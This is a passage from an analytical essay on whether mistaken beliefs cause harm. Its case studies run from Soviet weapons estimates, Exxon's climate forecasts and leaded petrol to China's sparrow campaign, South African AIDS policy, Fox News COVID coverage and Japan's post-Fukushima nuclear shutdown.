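Belfield chose cases in which people were mistaken, so the cases cannot show how often beliefs about a rival's sprint are false. Estimating that would require a list of every occasion on which a government feared, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was sprinting, and every sprint that nobody noticed. Belfield suggests that the British and Germans may have judged each other correctly when they built battleships before the First World War, and he notes that the Americans expected the Soviets to take much longer to build an atomic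 bomb than they did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets exploded their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Western governments failed to grasp the size of the Soviet biological programme until a defector described it in 1989. Early American estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high, but later ones erred in the other direction. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist whose work had done much to frighten people in the 1950s, compared later American forecasts with what the Soviets built and found that from 1962 onwards the forecasts had usually been too low.

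Kennedy once said that in an age of uncertainty, "I want us to err on the side of security." This is persuasive for the race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, since wrongly staying out might have left Hitler with a monopoly, while wrongly joining cost money and hastened a weapon that somebody would probably have built eventually. It is less persuasive for missiles. The United States already had a large force of nuclear bombers, and protecting them would have countered a Soviet lead if it was real without provoking anybody if it wasn't. Building a thousand missiles was not cautious in that sense, because the Soviets could see the buildup and it could provoke them.

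Governments also have trouble telling which optimistic and pessimistic forecasts to trust. In February 1960 the lowest forecasts of Soviet missile strength came from the Army and Navy, which predicted 50 missiles by the middle of 1961 and 200 by the middle of 1963. These were still too high, but much closer to the truth than anyone else's. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the Soviets had few missiles. Naval intelligence also had a bad record, which Kaplan traces to its head, Keith Brewer. Brewer had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not believe that any other country had the talent to repeat what he and his colleagues had done there. For years he refused to accept that the Soviet atomic test of 1949 had taken place.

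## Companies and planners who knew the risk

A company can hire scientists to study what its own product does, while the governments in those arms races had to guess what a rival was doing in secret. The American oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, was studying the effect of fossil fuels on the climate by the late 1970s. If accurate beliefs generally reduce harm, that research should have made the company less harmful.

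### Exxon's climate forecasts

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every global warming forecast they could find in 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. They found 16 temperature forecasts detailed enough to check, in seven of the internal documents and five of the papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues, and the other four came from outside research.

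Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They first compared the predicted and actual warming per decade. A good climate model can fail this comparison because of a wrong guess about how much fuel the world would burn, so they also compared the warming for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap. They counted a forecast as accurate if its difference from the observations was within the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first comparison and 12 passed the second. Some forecasts were high and low versions of the same graph. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed the first comparison and nine passed the second. They therefore report that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

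A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than predicting no warming scores zero. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as anyone else did. The company's forecasts averaged 67 percent, compared with 69 percent for eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 in an earlier study. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the first comparison.

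Their findings reached senior managers. In 1977 one of the scientists, James Black, showed Exxon's Management Committee a graph in which carbon dioxide made the Earth hotter than it had been for 150,000 years. A 1982 briefing containing the company's forecast circulated widely among managers. But in 1988 an internal memo set out a public strategy of emphasising the uncertainty in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Company scientists had predicted in the early 1980s that the human effect would become detectable around 2000, and the UN's climate panel had announced in 1995 that it had detected one. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982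 forecast gives a difference of 1.3°C.

ExxonMobil rejects this account. When the study appeared, a spokesman replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions, and that critics have presented well-meant internal debates about policy as a disinformation campaign. He cited a 2019 New York ruling in the company's favour. But that case concerned what the company told investors about the future cost of climate regulation, so it doesn't settle whether its statements about science were honest. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. Anyone can check their temperature comparisons against the documents, but their conclusion that the company misled the public depends more on judgement.

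The forecasts show what Exxon's scientists thought, and the briefings show that managers heard it, but neither shows what Raymond privately believed in 2000. He may have persuaded himself that the models were worthless, as Clifford's shipowner persuaded himself that his ship was sound. Even so, a lack of accurate information can't explain the company's conduct. Exxon would suffer very little of the damage from climate change, so in the threshold model a correct forecast gave it hardly any reason to sell less oil.

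The harm done by the public statements is much harder to estimate. Exxon had published some of its best forecasts in scientific papers, and outside scientists were giving governments nearly the same numbers. Governments that accepted those numbers often let emissions rise anyway. If Exxon had been frank, some countries might have acted sooner, but nobody can tell from the company's records how much sooner.

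### Leaded petrol

The companies that put lead into petrol knew less about the danger to the public than Exxon did, partly because they avoided finding out. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped engines from knocking, a fault that limited their power. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey later sold it through a joint company called Ethyl, and DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of GM, manufactured some of it.

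*Tetraethyl Lead*, a 1920s report in *Time* on the deaths of workers who handled the concentrated additive, distinguishes the hazards of making the additive, handling petrol in which it is diluted, and breathing the exhaust. The companies had good evidence that making it was dangerous. Physicians had recognised lead poisoning for centuries, and Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years, warned GM that it was "a creeping and malicious poison". Seven workers died at GM and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. In September 1924, DuPont engineers visited a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". In October five Bayway workers died within a week. Some of the victims had become so violent that colleagues put them in straitjackets.

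DuPont acknowledged in a confidential 1936 report that all three companies had already known the compound was extremely hazardous. DuPont was writing with hindsight and perhaps some wish to blame Standard Oil, but the earlier deaths support the claim. After the Bayway deaths, Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and held a bottle under his nose for a minute. He claimed only that a short exposure was harmless. Even if taking this risk shows that he sincerely believed that, it doesn't show that he thought it was safe to breathe the vapour day after day, as the Bayway workers had.

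The danger from exhaust was less certain. When the US Public Health Service asked whether leaded petrol might threaten the public, Midgley replied that GM had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". GM put the petrol on sale anyway in February 1923. It then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, under a contract that let GM control the release of the results. In October 1924 the Bureau reported that dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in the streets. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

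The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925) quotes Midgley's main defence, that the company had sold a great deal of leaded petrol without ill effects. Two years of sales were poor evidence about a poison that accumulates slowly. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had already predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

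On this question, the companies were more like Clifford's original shipowner than the liar who knows that the timbers are rotten. Their belief was unwarranted and turned out to be false, but it may have been sincere. Leaded petrol would be stronger evidence against the strong claim if the companies had known in 1925 what the exhaust would do.

The companies' claim that lead had no alternative is harder to defend. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would reduce engine knock. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce it, and in internal memos he called alcohol the fuel of the future. A few months after Midgley's speech, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. Cost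 and supply may have given the companies honest reasons to prefer lead, but their claim that nothing else worked was insincere.

The Public Health Service held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Newspapers had expected it to last four or five days, but it ended after one, and the organisers decided at the last minute not to hear from people who said they had safer additives. Six medical experts then had about seven months to study the danger. They reviewed tests on garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious symptoms of lead poisoning. One of the experts estimated everyone else's exposure using a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. Independent researchers who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than he had estimated.

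In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that it had studied few people for a short time, that wider use could create different conditions, and that the investigation must continue. No independent investigation followed for about forty years. The industry instead funded Robert Kehoe, who was both Ethyl's medical director and a university professor. He argued that the body coped naturally with lead below a certain level, and his threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood guided diagnosis until 1980.

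The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this theory in 1965 with evidence that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe told the Senate the next year that leaded petrol was not a public health problem. GM, by contrast, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and began making cars that ran on unleaded petrol a decade later. The company may have found the evidence easier to accept once it no longer profited from lead, but regulation was also tightening, which could explain the change. The United States had taken leaded petrol off the market by 1986. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, lead in petrol had by then damaged children's brains around the world, and it has caused millions of premature deaths.

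### "Error or lie?"

Historians can rarely find private papers like these for ordinary decisions. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, instead tried to infer dishonesty from the pattern of errors in cost estimates. They gathered data on 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. They compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation.

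The final cost was higher than the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. The average overrun was 28 percent across all projects, 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. The researchers argue that if the errors had been honest, about as many projects would have come in under the estimate as over it, and forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. Yet they found no significant improvement over 70 years. They conclude that promoters were probably lying to get their projects approved, but say they have not provided final proof.

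Their most direct evidence comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed people involved in American public transport projects in the 1980s. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the forecast cost and raised the forecast passenger numbers because a local politician wanted the project built. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

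Optimism could also produce one-sided errors, since forecasters may imagine a project going to plan and forget how many things can delay it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject this as the main explanation because a whole profession was unlikely to stay deluded for 70 years. But learning requires feedback, and their account of the research suggests that forecasters got little. Large projects last for many years, public accounts rarely track their total cost, and the researchers needed four years to assemble their sample. A forecaster who had changed jobs might never learn that he had been wrong. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism more weight, arguing in 2006 that it is the better explanation where political pressure is weak, and deliberate misrepresentation where pressure is strong.

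A third explanation is the winner's curse again, this time among projects instead of bidders, and it requires neither lies nor optimism. Suppose a hundred possible tunnels would each cost 100 to build and bring benefits worth 90. Honest engineers estimate the cost of half of them at 80 and the other half at 120. A government that builds every tunnel whose estimated cost is below its benefits will build the fifty with estimates of 80. All fifty will overrun by 25 percent and lose money, although the engineers' errors average zero. The other fifty tunnels are never built, so nobody discovers that their estimates were too high.

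The sample contains only completed projects, so it can't rule this out. Roads overrun less than railways, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest the reason is that American states receive most highway money by formula and have less reason to exaggerate, while cities compete for railway grants. But competition also makes selection stronger, since the projects with the most optimistic estimates win. Selection doesn't explain why experienced planners, over 70 years, evidently didn't add enough margin to their estimates to allow for it. That failure seems more likely if the people who approved projects preferred low figures.

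The overruns therefore show that the estimates were biased. Only Wachs's interviews give much reason to think planners knew this, and they cover a narrow group. Planners who did know would have altered more accurate forecasts too, so better forecasting methods would not have helped in those cases.

### Acting through other people's mistakes

Deception works only if somebody believes it. The company in the threshold model that knows the risk of disaster is 5 percent still wants to go ahead, at an average loss to society of 4. A regulator who cares about everyone would forbid the project at any risk above 1 percent, but if the company persuades the regulator that the risk is 0.5 percent, the project goes ahead and the harm follows. Correcting the regulator's belief would prevent the whole loss, even though the company has no false belief to correct.

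The harm still depends on a false belief, but the person who holds it is not the one who starts the project. In 1987, investors in the Channel Tunnel were told in the prospectus that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The 1926 committee also held a false belief, although Ethyl's engineers may have believed their own test. Investigators who looked only at what the companies knew would miss the mistaken belief that mattered most, but if they looked only at the regulator, they might treat the harm as an honest accident.

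If a government acts only on firm proof of danger, a company can avoid regulation by making the evidence look less settled than it is, without having to convince anyone that its product is safe. Critics call this manufactured doubt. The Exxon memo of 1988 openly describes such a strategy, and Kehoe's research had a similar effect whether or not he believed in it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite leaked documents showing that some industries recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians to speak up if the industries' products came under suspicion.

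Doubt is also a normal part of science, so its presence doesn't prove that anyone manufactured it. The medical committee stated real doubts about leaded petrol. Its caveats were reasons for more research, but they helped the companies almost as much as a finding of safety would have, because sales could continue in the meantime.

Correcting the public or the regulator helps only if they would then act. The politician who wanted a low forecast for his railway didn't need a more accurate one. The voters or the officials who awarded the grants didn't know the true cost, though they may have suspected that the figures were too low. If everyone had known that railways cost 45 percent more than promised, they could have added 45 percent to each estimate, and the lie would have misled them much less.

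### Missed dangers and false alarms

If companies often hide dangers, we would expect regulators to miss real dangers more often than they act on imaginary ones. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes, examines whether they do. The first volume, published in 2001, contained fourteen histories of hazards in which early warnings went unheeded. The editors had asked industry for examples of regulators acting on imaginary dangers but received none they thought suitable.

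For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 supposed false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists had since become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88, such as acid rain, the evidence indicated a real risk, and in another third it remained unsettled. In most of the others, no government had regulated the activity, or critics had considered only one of several risks.

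Hansen and Tickner's count can't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The editors chose the fourteen missed dangers, and the 88 alarms came mostly from a few critics of regulation, so neither group is a fair sample. The standard for a false alarm is also strict, since scientists can seldom prove that something is harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complains that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real. The definition also excludes false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In Britain, vaccination rates fell after a 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hansen and Tickner don't include this scare among their four false alarms because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

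The count does show that many alleged false alarms were not false. The four genuine false alarms differ from leaded petrol because officials acted on a danger that never arrived. One began in January 1976, when twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

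The officials feared an epidemic that did not come, but they had good reason to fear it. One of their expert advisers was wary of injecting 200 million people, so he suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. A few of his colleagues rejected the idea during a break in the meeting, saying distribution would take too long if the flu returned. If the government had adopted his plan, it could have been just as wrong about the epidemic without injecting anyone.

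## Natural experiments and historical statistics

Most of the cases so far concern a single decision with little to compare it to. When a decision affected some places more than others, the less affected places suggest what would have happened without it. Researchers have used such natural experiments, along with simpler calculations, to estimate how many people died because of decisions that seem to have rested on mistakes. These estimates usually cover only the link from the action to its consequences, not the link from the false belief to the action.

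### China's war on sparrows

In 1955 Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows were eating their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. The campaign began in earnest in 1958 as part of the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrialisation and collective farming. People smashed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots to keep the sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The government claimed two billion kills. Researchers doubt that figure because local officials had reasons to exaggerate, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with the economist Shaoda Wang. But within two years sparrows had almost disappeared from China.

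Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young mainly on insects, including some that destroy crops. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether China's campaign to kill sparrows worsened the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Nobody had counted the country's sparrows before the campaign, so the researchers scored each county on how well it suited them, using birdwatchers' recent sightings to work out which combinations of temperature, rainfall, soil and elevation sparrows live in. Provinces with higher scores tended to report more kills per square kilometre, though the relationship was noisy.

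Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so Frank and colleagues used county gazetteers, local histories mostly published in the 1990s, when no one had to meet a quota. They collected rice or wheat harvest figures for 610 rural counties and compared the change in harvests after 1958 between counties that suited sparrows well and counties that didn't. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between counties, such as soil quality, and of shocks that hit the whole country equally.

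Before the campaign, harvests in the two groups had followed similar paths. Between 1958 and 1961, each one-standard-deviation increase in the suitability score was associated with a 5.3 percent fall in rice and an 8.7 percent fall in wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not decline in the same way, and counties that suited sparrows later grew more sweet potatoes. This pattern would fit insects eating the crops. But a policy change may also explain the increase in sweet potatoes, because the government began to let farmers grow them on private plots after 1960, and the hungriest counties had the most reason to do so.

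The Great Leap Forward included many other harmful policies, and the result would be misleading if officials had pursued them more zealously where sparrows were common. Frank and colleagues compared the number of sparrows that each province reported killing with three signs of zeal. They found little relationship with steel production or the persecution of supposed rightists. Provinces that reported more kills did have more people eating in communal dining halls (the correlation of 0.44 is unlikely to be chance), which they attribute to three unusual provinces. Their harvest results hold when they account for these policies, although their most demanding test uses little more than half the sample. They also have no systematic records of insect outbreaks, so they cannot show directly that pests multiplied most where the sparrows had been.

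Deaths followed a similar pattern to harvests. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, equal to 9.6 percent of that year's average death rate. Counties in the upper half of the suitability scores had 13 more deaths per 1,000 than those in the lower half. The evidence is weaker for 1958 to 1961 as a whole. The difference between the two halves is about 5 deaths per 1,000 over that period, but the estimate using the exact scores is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

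From the yearly estimates, Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows caused nearly two million deaths and about a fifth of the famine's crop losses. Comparing counties shows how much worse those with high sparrow scores did than the others, but not how well the others would have done if China had kept its sparrows. To get totals, the researchers therefore assumed that the damage rose in proportion to a county's score, with no damage at a score of zero. The state was also moving grain between counties. Some of the food it took from high-scoring counties may have kept people alive elsewhere, in which case part of the measured difference is deaths shifted from one county to another.

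### Grain quotas and Mao's reversal

Crop losses of 5 to 9 percent are not usually enough to cause mass starvation. They did so much damage in China because the state collected part of each county's harvest and did not reduce the amount it demanded when the harvest fell. If a county grows 100 tonnes of grain and delivers 22, it keeps 78. If insects then cut the harvest to 93 tonnes while the quota rises to 30, the county keeps only 63, so a 7 percent drop in the harvest leaves it with 19 percent less food.

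In counties that suited sparrows well, the state's average share of the harvest rose from 21.5 percent in the mid-1950s to 29.2 percent between 1958 and 1961. It rose nearly as much in other counties over the whole period. But in 1960 the state took an especially large extra share from the counties that suited sparrows, and the extra deaths were concentrated in that year. Harvests there were still poor in 1961, but the state reduced its demands, and the difference in death rates between these counties and the others shrank. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the misguided quotas.

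All of this measures the harm the campaign did, so evidence of what the leaders believed has to come from elsewhere. In 1960 the vice premier, Tan Zhenlin, said that crop yields had been "growing steadily" and that the campaign had greatly reduced the damage from sparrows. He was defending a government policy, so his words don't establish what he privately thought. Frank and colleagues put more weight on the higher quotas in areas that had had many sparrows, which they take as a sign that the government sincerely expected better harvests there. But the leaders would not go hungry if they were wrong, and the exaggerated harvest reports they were receiving could have led them to raise the quotas whatever they thought about sparrows.

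Mao's later conduct is more persuasive. In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the Communist Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent him a report with detailed evidence about what sparrows eat. Mao read it and had it sent to the academy's scientists. In March 1960 he decided that the country should stop killing sparrows and kill bedbugs instead. He changed the policy within about four months of the report, which suggests that his mistake about sparrows had been a real reason for the campaign. But by then few sparrows were left to kill, so he gave up almost nothing by stopping.

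Mao's belief had also been unwarranted from the start. Before the campaign, the biologist Zhu Xi had warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered pest outbreaks, and had to import new birds. Zhu did not claim to know the net effect in China, and asked for more research before a decision. Mao therefore had access to the relevant facts in 1958 and went ahead anyway. Zhang's report may have succeeded where Zhu's warning failed because insects had by then stripped the leaves from trees in many cities. More information would have helped in 1958 only if Mao had been willing to listen. A trial in a few counties might have been harder to dismiss, and a mistake there would have done far less damage.

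### Homesteaders on the Great Plains

Unlike Mao, whose mistake starved other people, the settlers who took up dry land on the American Great Plains mostly bore the consequences of their own mistakes. In *“Rain Follows the Plow” and Dryfarming Doctrine* (2002), the economists Gary Libecap and Zeynep Kocabiyik Hansen examine two waves of settlement that collapsed, in western Kansas in 1893–94 and in eastern Montana in 1917–21. Settlers had arrived in wet years and had to guess whether the rain would last.

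Two mistaken theories encouraged the settlers. The first, expressed in the title's slogan, was that ploughing the prairie would make the climate wetter. Few people still took this seriously by 1900, so it helps explain settlement in Kansas more than in Montana. The second was dry-farming doctrine, which held that the right methods could store moisture in the soil. According to Libecap and Hansen, its supporters claimed that these methods would let a small wheat farm survive any dry period. Settlers who trusted the experts gave too little weight to the first signs of drought.

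Libecap and Hansen mainly study how beliefs affect action. They compared settlers' recorded behavior with a Bayesian model, which calculates how much each new season should change a farmer's view of the climate. They found that settlers responded to drought late because their expectations changed only gradually with each dry year.

This can be reasonable. Suppose a farmer is 90 percent sure that he lives in a wet climate, with a drought one year in ten, and gives a 10 percent chance to a dry climate, with droughts three years in ten. After one drought, he should still be 75 percent sure that the climate is wet. After two in a row, he should think the two climates equally likely. A farmer who started out too confident that the climate was wet could therefore reason correctly about every season and still lose his farm before he had seen enough droughts to persuade him to leave.

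Since the settlers bore most of the loss themselves, under the threshold model an accurate forecast would probably have reduced the harm. But there was no comparable group of settlers with accurate beliefs, so it's hard to say how many would have stayed away or farmed differently. Federal law also limited the size of a free homestead, at first to 160 acres. Drought hit small farms harder than large ones, but poor families that understood this could not necessarily have obtained more land, and some might have taken the risk anyway.

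The small farms also did harm that had less to do with false beliefs. The Dust Bowl of the 1930s was a decade of drought and severe wind erosion on the Great Plains. Similar droughts in the 1950s and 1970s did not cause comparable erosion. *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s* (Hansen and Libecap, 2003) attributes the difference partly to farm size. Soil that blew off one farm damaged the next, so much of the benefit of protecting a field went to the farmer's neighbours. On a small farm, protecting the soil was a poor use of scarce land and money, even for a farmer who fully understood erosion.

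### HIV drugs in South Africa

In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was under pressure to provide AZT, a drug that treats AIDS and helps prevent pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. He announced that AZT was toxic and that the government would not supply it. Clinical trials had documented the drug's side effects and shown that its benefits were much greater. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, although almost all scientists had long accepted that it did. This cast doubt on every drug that targets the virus.

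*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates how many deaths the delay caused between 2000 and 2005. For each year, it multiplies the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients the country could feasibly have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, for example, it estimates that South Africa could have treated 50 percent of patients but treated only 23 percent. Multiplying that 27-point gap by 320,000 AIDS deaths gives 86,400 deaths caused by the delay that year.

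| Year | AIDS deaths | Patients treated | Patients the country could have treated | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | Under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | Under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | Under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | Under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 lives. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed treatment would have given these people an average of 6.7 more years, for a loss of 2.2 million years of life. They made a similar calculation for nevirapine, a cheap drug that a mother and her baby each take once. They assumed it would have prevented 47 percent of infections among the babies it reached, and that a programme could have grown from 5 percent of infected mothers in 2000 to 55 percent in 2005. On those assumptions, about 35,000 babies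 caught HIV because of the delay, which adds 1.6 million lost years.

This calculation estimates the harm done by inaction, and it depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. If South Africa could have reached only 40 percent of patients by 2005, the estimate falls to 226,800 lives lost. If it could have reached 70 percent, the estimate rises to 503,300. Chigwedere and colleagues considered 50 percent cautious because neighbouring Botswana and Namibia, with similar resources per person, reached 85 and 71 percent. But South Africa had about 5.5 million people with HIV, more than the combined population of those two countries, and building a programme on that scale may have been harder.

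Another estimate uses a South African province for comparison instead of foreign countries. The Western Cape defied national policy and supplied the drugs. Nicoli Nattrass calculated that 343,000 deaths could have been prevented between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had moved as fast as that province, according to AIDSTruth, a website that campaigned against AIDS denial. This estimate covers a longer period than the previous one, so the two totals don't match as closely as they seem to. The Western Cape was also richer than most of the country, which probably made treatment easier to provide.

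Neither calculation shows that Mbeki's belief caused the delay. But sincere distrust of the drugs fits his government's conduct better than the most obvious alternative explanation, which is that the drugs were expensive in 1999. The government restricted the use of nevirapine that a manufacturer had offered free, and obstructed a $72 million grant that an international fund had awarded to the province of KwaZulu-Natal in 2002. A government that accepted the science and worried only about money would probably have welcomed both. Mbeki's government may have had other motives, including a wish to control foreign grants itself.

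The government then changed its policy, with little sign that it had changed its beliefs. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine more widely available, and a national treatment programme followed. Yet Chigwedere and colleagues note that the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, was still promoting lemon juice, beetroot and garlic as remedies in 2008. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports that treatment remained far below the planned level. The court therefore seems to have reduced the harm without correcting the belief, although officials who still doubted the drugs may have been slow to deliver them.

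### Two television hosts and COVID-19

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States gave their audiences different accounts of the new coronavirus. Both aired on Fox News, a conservative channel, one straight after the other. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from early February. Sean Hannity dismissed the danger until late February, when he began to change his position. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) used this difference in *Misinformation During a Pandemic* to study what viewers did and what happened to their communities.

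Comparing Hannity's audience with Carlson's is more informative than comparing, say, Fox viewers with readers of the *New York Times*, because Hannity's and Carlson's audiences were much more alike. Fox viewers and *Times* readers differ in politics, age and where they live, any of which could affect how they respond to a disease. In a survey of older Fox viewers, Hannity's audience reported taking precautions a few days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's a few days earlier. Since both audiences were on the same side, this difference makes it harder to argue, as Mercier and Altay do about rumours, that people merely repeat false beliefs that suit their side.

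The researchers then compared counties and found that more people caught the virus and died from it where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's. In the 2020 study, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two audiences was associated with roughly 30 percent more cases in mid-March and just over 20 percent more deaths at the end of the month. As IPS News explains, the gap in cases appeared in early March and the gap in deaths about two weeks later, roughly as expected if infections in late February and early March were responsible.

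Small delays can have large effects at the start of an epidemic. If infections double every three days, a community that takes precautions three days late begins with twice as many infected people. Most of those people may not have watched Hannity, since his viewers could infect anyone they met. The harm was therefore partly an externality, and Bursztyn and colleagues used an epidemiological model to show how much that externality mattered.

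People choose which programme to watch, so Hannity's viewers might have been less cautious even if he had never mentioned the virus. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that changes which programme people watch but has no other effect on the spread of disease, and chose the time of sunset. Many people turn on the television when it gets dark, whatever is on. Carlson's programme came before Hannity's, so where darkness fell between the two, some people would miss Carlson and see Hannity. The researchers combined this tendency with the local popularity of Fox News to predict how much Hannity people would watch for reasons unrelated to their opinions about the virus. Places with higher predicted viewing of Hannity also had more cases and deaths.

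Using sunset times as an instrument requires assuming that they affect the outcome through only one channel. But sunset times depend on where a place is within its time zone, and location also affects when travellers brought in the virus and how people spend their evenings. The researchers adjusted for geography, income, politics, health and other characteristics, and the estimated effect grew as they added more. This is mildly reassuring, because unmeasured differences often resemble measured ones, and adjusting for the measured ones did not weaken the result. Still, nobody can prove that the remaining differences did not bias the estimate.

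The study also doesn't observe the whole chain in the same people. The county figures link television viewing to deaths without measuring what anyone believed. The survey covers precautions, but people might have misremembered when they changed their behaviour. Viewers could also have copied a host's relaxed manner without holding any belief about the risk. Still, the most natural reading is that Hannity's viewers thought the virus was less dangerous and took precautions later, and that more people died as a result. No other study in this section offers evidence for both links.

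The effect may have been temporary, because the two hosts' coverage later converged. Some people who died in March might have caught the virus later in the year anyway, though by then doctors knew more about treating it. The comparison is between two broadcasters, so it doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had been perfectly informed.

The effect on people who trusted Hannity could have been the same whether he was sincerely mistaken or said what he thought his audience wanted to hear, because it was the viewers' beliefs that mattered. Trust in opinion programmes is common. In *Opinions as Facts* (2023), the later version of the study, Bursztyn and colleagues also report experiments in which people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when they could earn a large reward for learning objective facts.

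### Japan's nuclear shutdown

People can also die when a country overestimates a danger, rather than underestimating it as Hannity's viewers did. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied over 30 percent of Japan's electricity, and utilities replaced it mostly with imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more.

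*The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because of the higher prices. Japan had ten regional electricity companies, and each needed government permission to change its household prices. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, by up to nearly 40 percent, than in regions that had used almost none, where they rose by around 10 to 15 percent. The increases also came at different times. Because they reflected the companies' costs rather than households' demand, the researchers could use them much like an experiment.

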